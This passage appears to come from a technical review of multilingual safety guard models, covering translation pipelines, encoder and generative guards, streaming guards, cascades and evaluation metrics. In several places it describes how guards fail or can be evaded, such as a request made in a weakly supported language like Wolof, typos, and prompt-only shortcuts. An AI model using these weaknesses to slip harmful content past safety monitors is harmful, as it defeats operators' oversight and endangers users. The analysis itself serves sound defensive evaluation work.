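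Errors can occur before translation, during language detection. X-Guard sends a message straight to the classifier if it detects English, so Hindi or Urdu typed in Latin letters could skip the translator if the detector misidentifies it as English. Short messages are harder to identify because they contain so little text, and messages that mix languages need separate handling. It is safer to translate any message whose language is uncertain, since running English through a translator reduces accuracy only slightly.

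Translation adds a delay that grows with the length of the prompt. A classifier can process a prompt in one pass and output a single label, but a translator has to generate the whole prompt again in English, token by token. The added delay is small for a one-line question but could be longer than users will tolerate for a pasted contract. The operator also pays for the extra computation, even though nearly all such text is harmless.

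Using an outside translation service also means sending it users' private messages, including questions about health, debt or immigration status. The best results depended on such a service, with GPT-4o as the translator in nine of the 11 languages where Bell and colleagues' best translation pipeline beat chance. An operator can run NLLB or mBART on its own machines instead, but NLLB wasn't the best translator in any of the 17 languages.

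### Choosing between them

Translating first makes most sense when an operator has a good English guard and a good translator for the language, but no multilingual guard that works in it. It also suits jobs where delay doesn't matter, such as reviewing stored conversations, and policies so specialised that labelled examples exist only in English.

In major languages, a multilingual guard is usually a better default than translation. In Arabic, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score within about 10 points of the best English scores. They also avoid the translation delay and don't send text to a translation company. They process slang as the user typed it, but this helps only if their training covered it.

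Neither the translator nor the multilingual guard is dependable in the languages with the least training text. X-Guard's results in Bambara and Manipuri are no better than flagging everything. An operator serving these languages should have native speakers write a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts and run both systems on them. Even 100 prompts of each kind would reveal a 20-point difference in recall or false positive rate, but would not reliably reveal a 5-point difference.

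Running both the pipeline and the guard, and blocking a message if either flags it, would catch more harmful prompts. If their errors were independent, the pipeline with recall 0.81 and the guard with recall 0.75 would together catch about 95% of harmful prompts. But under the same assumption, two systems that each flag 10% of safe prompts would together flag 19%, so the combination suits operators who can send flagged messages for review instead of blocking them.

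## Encoder classifiers and generative guards

An encoder classifier turns the text into a vector and scores it with a small output layer. A generative guard is a language model that writes its label as text. The choice between them affects how long users wait, what each check costs and how easily the operator can change the policy. Its effect on accuracy is harder to establish, because the guards in most published comparisons also differ in size and training data.

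### From text to verdict

Bielik Guard is a simple example of an encoder classifier. Its smaller version, with 124 million parameters, turns a Polish message into a vector v of 768 numbers. For each of its five harm categories, the output layer then computes

score = σ(w · v + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Each category has its own weights w and constant b, and the guard flags the text in every category whose score passes the threshold. The output layer has only 3,845 adjustable numbers, so almost all the information about Polish that the guard uses is in the encoder.

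Wróbel and colleagues trained the model so that its scores reflect how far people agree. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with seven or eight ratings per text, and the training target for each category was the share of raters who chose it. If 66% of raters called a text hateful, the target was 0.66. A score near 0.5 therefore suggests that people would disagree about the text. A guard trained on majority labels has less chance to learn where people disagree.

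LionGuard 2 and OmniGuard, described earlier, train only a small classifier on vectors from an existing model, so retraining them is cheap.

*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a more flexible encoder, which reads a list of label names together with the text. It produces one vector for the text and one for each label, then scores how well each label vector matches the text vector. The operator can supply different labels without retraining the model.

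Generative guards take a longer input than encoder classifiers. The prompt for Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version of Qwen3Guard that checks complete texts, contains the task, the safety policy, the categories, the conversation and the required output format. The model then generates the label and category token by token.

An operator who wants a score as well as a label can read it from the model's probabilities. At the position where the label belongs, the model multiplies its current vector h by a set of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If we compare only the tokens for "safe" and "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is

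P(unsafe) = e^(w_unsafe · h) / (e^(w_unsafe · h) + e^(w_safe · h)) = σ((w_unsafe − w_safe) · h)

A generative guard uses the encoder's formula with a different vector, h, which it computes from the policy as well as the text, usually with a much larger model. A reasoning guard such as *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) writes an explanation before its verdict, so h also depends on the explanation. Policy-following guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the operator's written policy as part of the input.

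| Design | Example | Languages in training or claimed | Work per check | To change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with fixed categories | Bielik Guard | 1 | One pass | Relabel data, retrain |
| Unchanged text model, small classifier | LionGuard 2 | 4 | One pass | Relabel data, retrain the classifier |
| Encoder that reads the labels | Opir | 23 | One pass | Supply new labels |
| Generative guard | Qwen3Guard-Gen | 119 | One pass, then a few tokens | Edit the prompt, perhaps retrain |
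| Reasoning guard | MrGuard | 5 | One pass, then an explanation | Edit the prompt, perhaps retrain |

### A small Polish encoder against Llama Guard

The fairest comparison of the two designs comes from Krasnodębska and colleagues, who trained both on the same Polish data. The encoder was HerBERT, which has 124 million parameters, and the generative guard was the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, about 65 times larger. The test set had 900 texts with human-checked labels. For a second version of the test, the researchers made between 1 and 20 random changes to each text, such as typos, altered diacritics and swapped letters. The scores are F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes:

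| Training data | Llama Guard 3, original text | HerBERT, original text | Llama Guard 3, perturbed text | HerBERT, perturbed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,487 human-annotated Polish examples | 88.9 | 92.7 | 78.2 | 91.3 |
| Plus 8,029 translated from WildGuardMix | 88.6 | 93.1 | 78.9 | 90.1 |
| Plus 135,497 from PolyGuardMix | 93.8 | 93.5 | 81.4 | 87.9 |

On the original text, the encoder led by almost 4 points with only the human-annotated data, and the two were level with all the data. On perturbed text, the encoder led in every comparison, by 6.5 to 13 points.

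HerBERT did worse on text unlike its training data. On WildGuardMix test responses translated into Polish, the version trained only on human-annotated examples scored 67.8, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard. Training on all the data nearly closed that gap (82.8 for HerBERT and 83.6 for Llama Guard), but the added data came largely from the same collection as the test. On the English version of these responses, the fully trained encoder scored 63.7 and Llama Guard 83.6, so a small encoder built for one language is a poor choice if users often switch to another.

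HerBERT's resistance to typos may not extend to other encoders. When Wróbel and colleagues perturbed their own test set, the smaller Bielik Guard's F1 fell from 77.5 to 63.8. Its recall fell from 80.8% to 62.1%, while it passed harmless text about as often as before, so almost all the added errors were harmful texts it missed. The F1 of the larger version, with 443 million parameters, fell less, from 79.1 to 69.4. Bielik Guard has to assign categories to short texts, where a few typos can obscure the one word that determines the category. HerBERT's test consisted mostly of assistants' answers, which are usually longer and may still contain enough readable words to classify them.

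### False alarms on Polish prompts

In the test on Polish user prompts mentioned earlier, Wróbel and colleagues ran several guards on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts. Annotators judged each guard's flags by that guard's own policy. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Guard | Design | Parameters | Flags | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard | Encoder | 124 million | 85 | 66 | 19 |
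| HerBERT-PL-Guard | Encoder | 124 million | 206 | 65 | 141 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Generative | 8 billion | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Generative | 1 billion | 537 | 42 | 495 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Generative | 0.6 billion | 581 | 66 | 515 |

Bielik Guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard and the smallest Qwen3Guard correctly flagged almost the same number of prompts, so the large differences in their precision come from false alarms. They may have correctly flagged different prompts, since their policies differ. Annotators didn't label prompts that no guard had flagged, so nobody knows how much harm each guard missed.

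Both encoders raised fewer false alarms than any generative guard, but the encoder design is probably not the main reason. The two encoders have the same size and nearly the same structure, yet HerBERT-PL-Guard raised seven times as many false alarms as Bielik Guard. Bielik Guard's training data included real prompts from Polish users, which is the kind of text used in this test. It also has only five categories, which leave fewer ways to flag a harmless message. Qwen3Guard's count may also depend on whether the researchers treated its "controversial" label as a flag.

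### Opir and the price of speed

Opir has two multilingual versions, one built on the general multilingual encoder mDeBERTaV3 and the other on mmBERT, also a general multilingual encoder. Stepanov and Smechov trained both on translations into 23 languages, 18 of them European. The mmBERT version, which has fewer than 100 million parameters according to the paper, only classifies text as safe or unsafe. The mDeBERTaV3 version also labels toxicity, jailbreaks and harm categories.

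They measured speed on texts of 1,024 tokens, and accuracy on several test sets, including PolyGuard's. F1 is again averaged over both classes:

| Guard | Typical delay (ms) | Texts per second | PolyGuard prompts (F1) | PolyGuard responses (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opir, mDeBERTaV3 | 13 | 124 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| Opir, mmBERT | 16 | 307 | 58.7 | 68.8 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B | 72 | 81 | 87.4 | 82.5 |
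| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 91 | 65 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3, 8B | 98 | 62 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 309 | 24 | 90.7 | 87.3 |

The paper describes every Opir version as at least ten times faster than the Nemotron guard, but in its own figures the multilingual versions are six to seven times faster. The saving in computation is smaller still. The mDeBERTaV3 version responds about seven times faster than Qwen3Guard but handles only about twice as many texts per second, probably because the generative guards were processing several texts at once.

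Opir is faster but much less accurate on multilingual prompts. The smallest PolyGuard scores 18 points higher than the better multilingual Opir and takes about 60 milliseconds longer, which few users would notice when a chat reply takes seconds. On responses, the two score nearly the same. As noted earlier, this test favours PolyGuard, but Opir's training data also includes part of the English collection on which the test is based.

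A larger Opir trained only on English scored 81.2 on the same multilingual prompts, 12 points above the multilingual version. Most of the test's languages are European, which may have helped the English-only model. The result suggests that the multilingual version's weakness comes from its particular encoder or its training, so other multilingual encoders could do better.

Qwen3Guard's response score in the table looks too low. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an F1 of about 77 for the unsafe class alone on the same responses, and averaging in the safe class normally raises the figure, as it does for the larger PolyGuard, from 74.1 to 87.3. The way Stepanov and Smechov ran Qwen3Guard on responses may have lowered its score.

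### Qwen3Guard's third label

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The Qwen Team had few examples with this label, so it created them from disagreements between models:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, train two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. One becomes more permissive than the other.
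3. Run both models on the second half, and label a text "controversial" if they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger Qwen model then helped correct the labels. "Controversial" therefore mostly means that a text is near a model's decision boundary. It may be there because people disagree about it or because it is hard for the model to classify, which is more likely in a language the model handles less well.

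The third label helps only if the operator picks the right mode. The Qwen Team compared 4-billion-parameter guards trained with and without it on seven sets of English prompts. Averaging the published F1 scores gives 85.8 for the two-label guard. The three-label guard averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode when the same mode is used for every set. It reaches 89.4 only if the better mode is picked separately for each set.

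The better mode can depend on the type of prompt, even within one language. On a Chinese translation of ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the 8-billion-parameter guard scored 78.7 in loose mode and 68.0 in strict mode. On Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, it scored 72.3 in loose mode and 88.6 in strict mode. A company running a general chatbot would therefore need a different mode from one enforcing Qwen's political policy.

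The choice between strict and loose mode matters much less for responses. On PolyGuard's test responses, the same guard's strict and loose scores differ by at most 2 points in every reported language. In Arabic, where loose mode lost 45 points on RTP-LX's toxic prompts, the scores are 77.2 and 77.5. Loose mode therefore doesn't always score much lower in Arabic, and an operator can reasonably use different modes for prompts and responses.

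### How much size matters

PolyGuard allows a cleaner test of the effect of model size than most guards, because Kumar and colleagues trained versions with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same data, both starting from Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | PolyGuard 0.5B | PolyGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Own test, harmful prompts | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Own test, refusals | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Own test, harmful responses | 66.8 | 74.1 |
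| RTP-LX, English | 92.3 | 91.3 |
| RTP-LX, multilingual | 71.6 | 83.2 |
| MultiJail, English | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| MultiJail, multilingual | 73.6 | 86.4 |

On PolyGuard's own test, the large version scores only 3 points higher on prompts and 7 on responses than the small one, though it is 14 times larger. Average scores can hide a large loss outside English. On RTP-LX and on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, the small version is as good as the large one in English but 12 to 13 points worse on the multilingual parts. On the other two test sets in the same comparison, the gaps are similar in English and the other languages.

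Qwen3Guard also gained more from added size in other languages than in English. In strict mode on RTP-LX, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised F1 by about 2 points in English, 13 in Arabic and 12 across thirty less widely tested languages. This is probably because a small model learns English well from abundant English text but has less capacity left for other languages. An operator who tests a small guard only in English could conclude that the larger one isn't worth the money.

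The gap was larger on Krasnodębska and colleagues' Polish test, where the small PolyGuard scored 74.5 and the large one 92.4. HerBERT, a quarter the size of the small PolyGuard, scored 93.5. Its training data came from the same source as the test, which gave it an advantage, but the result suggests that a small model can work well if it only has to handle one language.

### Reasoning before the verdict

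MrGuard is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that checks prompts. Yang and colleagues trained it in three stages.

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini write explanations for about 30,000 labelled English prompts and translate 2,000 of the prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The model then relabelled each translation, and the researchers dropped any whose label had changed. It also wrote explanations for the translations, in English and in the target language.

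In the second stage, they fine-tuned the Llama model to produce the explanations and labels.

The third stage was reinforcement learning. The guard writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer earns a reward for correct formatting, for the right label, for an explanation from which a separate classifier can recover the right label, and, on harder examples, for using the prompt's language. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the group:

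advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The examples get harder during training, moving from plain translations to versions with slang, local places and local institutions. Yang and colleagues measured difficulty by translating each version back into English and comparing it with the original. The less similar the result, the later the example appeared.

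This measure can't distinguish a difficult example from a wrong one. Native speakers rated samples in three languages from 0 (the safety label changed) to 2 (the label and meaning both stayed the same). In Arabic, plain translations averaged 1.98 and the most difficult versions averaged 1.32. Some of the text the guard learned last may therefore have been mislabelled.

MrGuard outscored every guard it was compared with on five multilingual tests. Its lead over the runner-up, GuardReasoner, averaged about 10 points of F1 in MrGuard's training languages and 15 in others. GuardReasoner also writes explanations but was trained only on English data, so this lead can't be credited to reasoning. Aegis 2.0 is a better comparison because it has the same underlying model and English data as MrGuard but doesn't reason. On XSafety, Aegis 2.0 averaged 35.3, while MrGuard scored 88.8 after fine-tuning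 and 93.5 after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning added explanations and translations together, and Yang and colleagues report no version trained on the translations without explanations.

Some of MrGuard's lead may also come from flagging prompts more strictly, because three of the five tests contain only harmful prompts. For a fourth, built from real conversations, the researchers counted a prompt as unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

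The explanations also help moderators handling appeals, who can read why the guard blocked a message. But they are not always coherent. A judge model rated 93% of the sentences in Chinese explanations as coherent, but only 81% in Arabic. Without the reward for using the prompt's language, the guard wrote its explanations mostly in English, and its accuracy barely changed.

Explanations also make the guard slower, because a generative guard's delay is roughly

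delay = time to read the input + tokens written × time per token

If a guard took 10 milliseconds to generate each token, a five-token label would take 50 milliseconds and an 80-token explanation would take 800. Models often need more tokens to write the same sentence in Hindi or Arabic than in English, so users of those languages would wait longer. Even without explanations, output length may partly explain why the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard took three times as long as the slightly larger Qwen3Guard. PolyGuard writes separate verdicts on the prompt, the response and the refusal.

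### Changing the policy

Suppose a government bans adverts for online gambling, and an operator wants its guard to flag requests for them. Bielik Guard has no category for these adverts, so its makers would have to collect examples, add an output and retrain the model. With an encoder like Opir, the operator could add a label such as "gambling advertising". With a generative guard, the operator could add a paragraph to the prompt.

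A guard that accepts a new policy won't necessarily apply it well. Even with labels from existing test sets, the category accuracy of Opir's mDeBERTaV3 version was only 55.6% on PolyGuard's prompts. Its accuracy was 42.2% on OR-Bench's main set of harmless prompts that look harmful, which Stepanov and Smechov describe as a calibration problem. A generative guard trained on only one policy may also keep applying it after the operator edits the prompt.

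Krasnodębska and colleagues' Polish test gives some evidence on written policies. The researchers used OpenAI's general-purpose models as guards and gave each one the names of Llama Guard's categories, the names with definitions, or one example per category. Definitions raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 for separating safe from unsafe text from 82.6 to 85.9, but lowered its score for choosing the right category from 62.7 to 60.7. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, scored 69.0 with the names alone and 43.7 with the examples, no better than calling every text unsafe. More detail in a policy can therefore make a small model perform worse.

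None of the general models matched HerBERT, the trained encoder, at separating safe from unsafe text. But GPT-4.1 scored higher at naming the category (78.3 to HerBERT's 66.3), although the paper describes HerBERT as the best at this overall. The order reversed on perturbed text.

These results show how models apply one policy in Polish, but not whether they follow an edited policy. To test that, researchers would have to change one rule and check, in each language, that verdicts change only on the affected texts. An operator can run a small version of this test with a few dozen prompts per language before relying on an edited policy.

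Some guards let the operator choose when to use reasoning. According to Stepanov and Smechov, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B has a fast classification mode and an optional reasoning mode for custom policies.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger guard

An operator can also combine designs in a cascade. A small guard scores every message and makes the decision when its score is very low or very high. It passes everything in between to a larger or reasoning guard. If u is the share of messages it passes on, then

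average delay = delay of the small guard + u × delay of the large guard

The mDeBERTaV3 version of Opir takes 13 milliseconds per message and Qwen3Guard takes 91, so running Opir first and passing 10% of messages on to Qwen3Guard takes about 22 milliseconds on average. If Opir's scores are uncertain for 40% of messages in some language, the average for that language rises to about 50 milliseconds, still well below the 91 it would take to send every message to Qwen3Guard.

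The cascade can't correct the small guard's confident mistakes, because it never passes those prompts to the large guard. Suppose the small guard receives 100 harmful prompts, flags 70, clears 10 and passes on 20, of which the large guard catches 16. The cascade misses 14, and even with a perfect large guard it would miss the 10 that the small guard cleared. This matters most in languages where the small guard has little training data, because it may be confidently wrong. Astroware's early guard rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe, so a cascade would have blocked the sentence without passing it to the large guard.

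The operator therefore needs to check the small guard's confident decisions in each language, using harmful and harmless messages that people have labelled. If too many of those decisions are wrong in a language, it is safer to send every message in that language straight to the large guard, provided the large guard does better there.

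## Checking the response as well as the prompt

Some harm appears only in the assistant's answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), which describes Astroware's response guard, gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. A prompt guard couldn't have caught this, because the question was harmless.

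Checking the response also helps when the prompt and the answer are in different languages. Suppose someone asks in Wolof for bomb-making instructions in French. A prompt guard that works poorly in Wolof may let the request through, but a response guard that works well in French can still block the answer. However, an attacker can remove this advantage by asking for the answer in Wolof too.

When the answer is in the same language as the prompt, response guards lose about as much accuracy outside English as prompt guards do. *SEA-SafeguardBench* tested 20 models on English and seven Southeast Asian languages. On general topics, the average area under the precision–recall curve was 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English, for both prompts and responses. For requests for culturally harmful content, the drop was 5.4 points on the prompts and 5.8 on the responses.

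### Are responses harder to judge?

PolyGuard's best F1 on its own test is 87.1 for prompts and 74.1 for responses. Responses are likely to be harder to classify because a refusal and a set of instructions can follow the same prompt and share much of its vocabulary, so the guard has to judge how much help the text gives. *SingGuard* (2026), a report from Ant Group on a guard for text and images, adds that a neutral-looking answer can be unsafe in the context of the question. For example, "Heat it for ten minutes" could be unsafe in a reply about explosives.

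But the two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because about 43% of the test's prompts are harmful, compared with 16.6% of its responses. If PolyGuard's precision and recall on prompts are both 87.1%, it flags about 10% of safe prompts. With the same recall and false positive rate on responses, its F1 would be about 74. PolyGuard may therefore be no worse at judging responses than prompts.

Rarity doesn't explain every gap. On WildGuardMix's English test portion, Astroware's prompt guard scored 95.9 on prompts, while its response guard scored 71.9 on responses. By the same calculation, rarity alone would lower 95.9 only to about 91. The response guard missed 30.1% of the harmful responses. It is a different model from the prompt guard, so its training may be partly responsible.

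Other guards do as well on responses as on prompts. Bramhecha and colleagues report an average F1 of 88.0 for prompts and 88.5 for responses across IndicGuard's training languages. Whether responses are harder to classify than prompts seems to depend on the test and the guard.

The guards also differ in how well they judge responses outside English. On PolyGuard's test responses, the largest Qwen3Guard scored between 76.6 and 78.4 in strict mode in each of nine languages, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 in English, about 55 in French and Spanish, which it officially supports, and 46.8 in Arabic, which it doesn't.

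### Scoring an answer while the assistant writes it

If a guard needs the complete answer, the operator can either show the text as it arrives, and risk showing something harmful, or hold it back and make the user wait. A streaming guard avoids this by computing a score after every token:

p_t = probability that the answer is unsafe, given the prompt and the first t tokens of the answer

An operator could instead run an ordinary guard repeatedly. The Qwen Team simulated this by resubmitting the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. For a 512-token answer, the guard runs 16 times and processes 4,352 tokens, while a streaming guard processes each token once.

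The operator also needs a rule for when to stop a response. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, flags an answer when two tokens in a row count as unsafe or controversial, so one odd score isn't enough to trigger it. The English version of HaloGuard 2.0 stops when two consecutive scores reach 0.70 or a single score reaches 0.975. The single-score rule lets it catch very short harmful answers.

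When a response is streamed, the guard can also err by stopping it too soon or too late. An answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping there may cut off a harmless explanation, but waiting may let the user see part of the procedure. Lenin and colleagues suggest that operators who can't tolerate any leakage hold back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

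Most tests measure neither error. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, counts an answer as flagged if a streaming guard triggers at any point, so a guard gets full credit for catching a harmful answer even if it triggers after the user has read the instructions. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) scores guards separately on their overall verdict, using the highest score in an answer, and on locating the harm, using the score at each token. It found that Kelp, another streaming guard, favoured the overall verdict and was substantially worse at locating the harm.

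Stopping at the first alarm also gives long answers more chances to trigger a false one. If a guard had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping a safe answer at each token, it would stop about 5% of safe 500-token answers and 10% of safe 1,000-token answers. The scores of neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real increase would be smaller. But a stopping rule tuned on English could still cut off more safe answers in Hindi, where answers often take more tokens.

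Streaming costs the small Qwen3Guard more accuracy outside English. The table gives F1 in strict mode on PolyGuard's test responses:

| Qwen3Guard version | English | Arabic | Japanese | Korean | Eight less widely tested languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, complete answer | 75.7 | 75.8 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| 0.6B, streaming | 76.1 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| 8B, complete answer | 78.4 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 77.0 |
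| 8B, streaming | 76.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 |

The Qwen Team says streaming lowers scores by about two points on average. The smallest model loses nothing in English and 4 to 6 points in the other columns. The largest model loses 1 to 4 points in every column.

### Finding the first unsafe token

To train a streaming guard, developers need to know where each harmful answer becomes harmful, but most datasets have only one label for the whole answer. The Qwen Team worked out the position automatically:

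1. Cut the harmful answer off after a given token and have several language models write continuations.
2. Run Qwen3Guard-Gen on each completed answer. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate.
3. Show a larger Qwen model only the text up to that token and ask whether it is already unsafe.
4. Take the earliest token that passes both checks. Label it and everything after it with the answer's original label, and everything before it as safe.

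Step 3 is necessary because language models can continue harmless text in harmful ways. Without it, an opening such as "Here is what you need" could count as unsafe because of what usually follows. Both checks rely on Qwen models, so any mistakes those models make in a language could end up in the streaming guard's training data.

To test how promptly Qwen3Guard-Stream detects harm, the Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first alarm fell within that sentence in almost 86% of them. It detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 samples that also contained the assistant's reasoning. These figures aren't broken down by language, so they don't show whether the guard detects harm as promptly in Thai as in English.

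### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters and a small output layer that scores each token of the answer. Lenin and colleagues work for Astroware, so the results below are the company's own.

They first trained an English guard on 478,532 responses. Of the 144,721 unsafe ones, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. The guard could therefore do well in training by relying on the prompt, much as Astroware's early prompt guard had relied on the Chinese script.

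To find out whether it did, they built 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The guard handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful answer, it did so a median of 40 tokens before the harm began.

Lenin and colleagues also note that the guard never flagged only the safe answer, and argue that a guard that read the answers sometimes would. That argument is weak, since a perfect guard never would either. A guard that used only the prompt would get every pair wrong, so the 13.9% suggests that this one used the answer to some extent. The early alarms are better evidence that it relied mostly on the prompt.

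PolyGuard may have a similar problem. On responses from the over-refusal test XSTest, the Qwen Team measured an F1 of 63.4 for PolyGuard and 94.7 for WildGuard. Flagging safe answers to alarming questions would lower PolyGuard's score, but we can't confirm that cause from F1 alone.

Astroware's remedy was a second training set of 106,043 responses, split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. Each safe response is paired with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length. About half of the unsafe responses begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal, so the guard can't classify them correctly from the opening alone.

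Two earlier attempts had gone wrong. In the first, the company relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe twins. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points. In the second, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. The guard then handled 88% of the pairs correctly, but its average F1 on six English test sets rose by only 0.16 points. It had probably learned to recognise the models' writing styles, so the company now has the same model write both twins.

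Training on the new data alone wasn't enough. In an early round, the corrected guard scored an average F1 of 69.1, below the original's 72.8. Astroware therefore averaged each of the two models' parameters:

released guard = ½ × original guard + ½ × corrected guard

The released English guard scored 83.6, with 38% fewer false positives than the original. Some of this gain may be specific to the test sets, because Astroware designed the new data partly around the original guard's errors on them.

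Averaging also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, the corrected guard caught 72.6% of answers that turn harmful partway through, while the averaged guard caught only 47.6%, although the averaged guard had the higher F1 (81.0 against 76.3). Lenin and colleagues give no pair score for the released guard, so we don't know how much it still relies on the prompt shortcut.

### HaloGuard 2.0 in 17 languages

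The multilingual version is a separate model with the same design. Astroware trained it on 1,055,192 responses from PolyGuardMix, then applied a separate round of correction and averaging. The paired English data described above was for the English model.

On PolyGuard's test responses, the multilingual version averaged an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 78.1, and the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 75.8.

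| Language | HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual version (F1) |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.4 |
| English | 87.1 |
| Italian | 86.6 |
| Arabic | 82.7 |
| Korean | 82.5 |
| Czech | 82.1 |
| Thai | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 64.2 |

The table shows the three highest and five lowest scores. In Hindi, the guard missed 22.2% of harmful responses and flagged 12.8% of safe ones, compared with 4.6% and 4.7% in English. Poor translation of the training data doesn't fully explain the gap, since the same translator produced the Swedish and Polish data, and the guard scored about 86 in both.

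The comparison with Qwen3Guard strongly favours HaloGuard because HaloGuard's training data, like PolyGuard's, is closely related to the test. Astroware also built the multilingual correction data from the guard's failures on this test. Lenin and colleagues checked that no prompt–response pair from the test appears in PolyGuardMix, but the correction could still fit the test's particular difficulties.

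Before the correction, the multilingual guard scored 64.9, lower than the smallest PolyGuard (66.8) and the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream (70.6). HaloGuard's whole lead therefore comes from the phase that used the test. A fair comparison would need a multilingual test that played no part in training, and Lenin and colleagues don't report one.

The result also shows little about when the guard stops an answer. PolyGuardMix has one label per response, so Astroware marked every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, including any harmless opening. In English, training on responses that were harmful from the start had encouraged the prompt shortcut. The multilingual guard could have the same weakness, and Astroware reports neither a pair test nor a timing test for it. The guard's stopping rule requires three consecutive high scores, so it can't flag an answer of only one or two tokens.

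### Prompts and responses in different languages

Searches found no test that pairs ordinary prompts in one language with responses in another. Each conversation in PolyGuard's test and in HaloGuard 2.0's training data is in a single language. The Wolof-to-French example at the start of this section is therefore based only on reasoning.

The closest evidence comes from guards for AI agents, which check actions such as sending an email or making a payment. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* translated the user's request into five languages and left the agent's actions and the rest of the record unchanged. On average across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed verdicts more often than ordinary noise would, by between 1.5 percentage points (French) and 4.4 (Amharic). Recall for one of these guards, Nemotron Nano 9B, fell by 7.4 points when the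 request was in Amharic.

Many of the extra changes occurred where the agent's written reasoning had restated the original English request. The researchers suspect that the guards reacted to the mismatch between languages. If so, a response guard might also be less reliable when a Hindi question gets an English answer, even if the guard handles both languages well.

The strongest guard in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the prompt, so the prompt's language couldn't have affected them. But a response guard can't safely ignore the prompt, because some responses are harmful only in context.

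Researchers could build the missing test from existing data. PolyGuard's test contains the same 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, so researchers could pair each Hindi prompt with the English version of its response, and the reverse. Comparing a guard's error rates on these pairs with its error rates on all-Hindi and all-English conversations would show how much the language of each part affects them.

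## Measuring accuracy across many languages

Most comparisons of multilingual guards use a single F1 score per test, but that score depends on the test as well as the guard. Let π be the share of test items that are harmful, R the guard's recall and F its false positive rate. Then

F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of safe ones on every test. Its F1 still ranges from 0.95 to 0.15:

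| Harmful share of the test | Guard's precision | Guard's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |

On a test with only harmful items, F drops out of the formula and F1 becomes 2R/(1 + R). A guard that flags everything then gets a perfect score. Four of CREST's six tests and three of MrGuard's five contained only harmful items.

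Some papers average the F1 of the unsafe class with that of the safe class. On a balanced test, a guard that flags everything then scores 0.33 instead of 0.67, because it never identifies a safe item. The average still changes with the proportion of harmful items in the test.

The miss rate and the false positive rate don't depend on the share of test items that are harmful, so a test should report both for each language. An operator can then combine them with the harmful share of its own traffic to estimate precision. Both rates still depend on which items the test contains. For example, a guard will flag fewer harmless questions about the weather than about chemical safety.

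### The worst language, and agreement between languages

If a guard misses 5% of harmful prompts in 16 languages and 60% in a seventeenth, its average miss rate is about 8%. Real gaps can be even larger. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites results from RabakBench, a Singaporean test, where WildGuard's F1 was 0.79 on Singlish and 0.02 on Tamil. Amazon's service did much better on Singlish than on Chinese, where it scored almost zero. Anyone who reports an average should therefore also report the score for the worst language.

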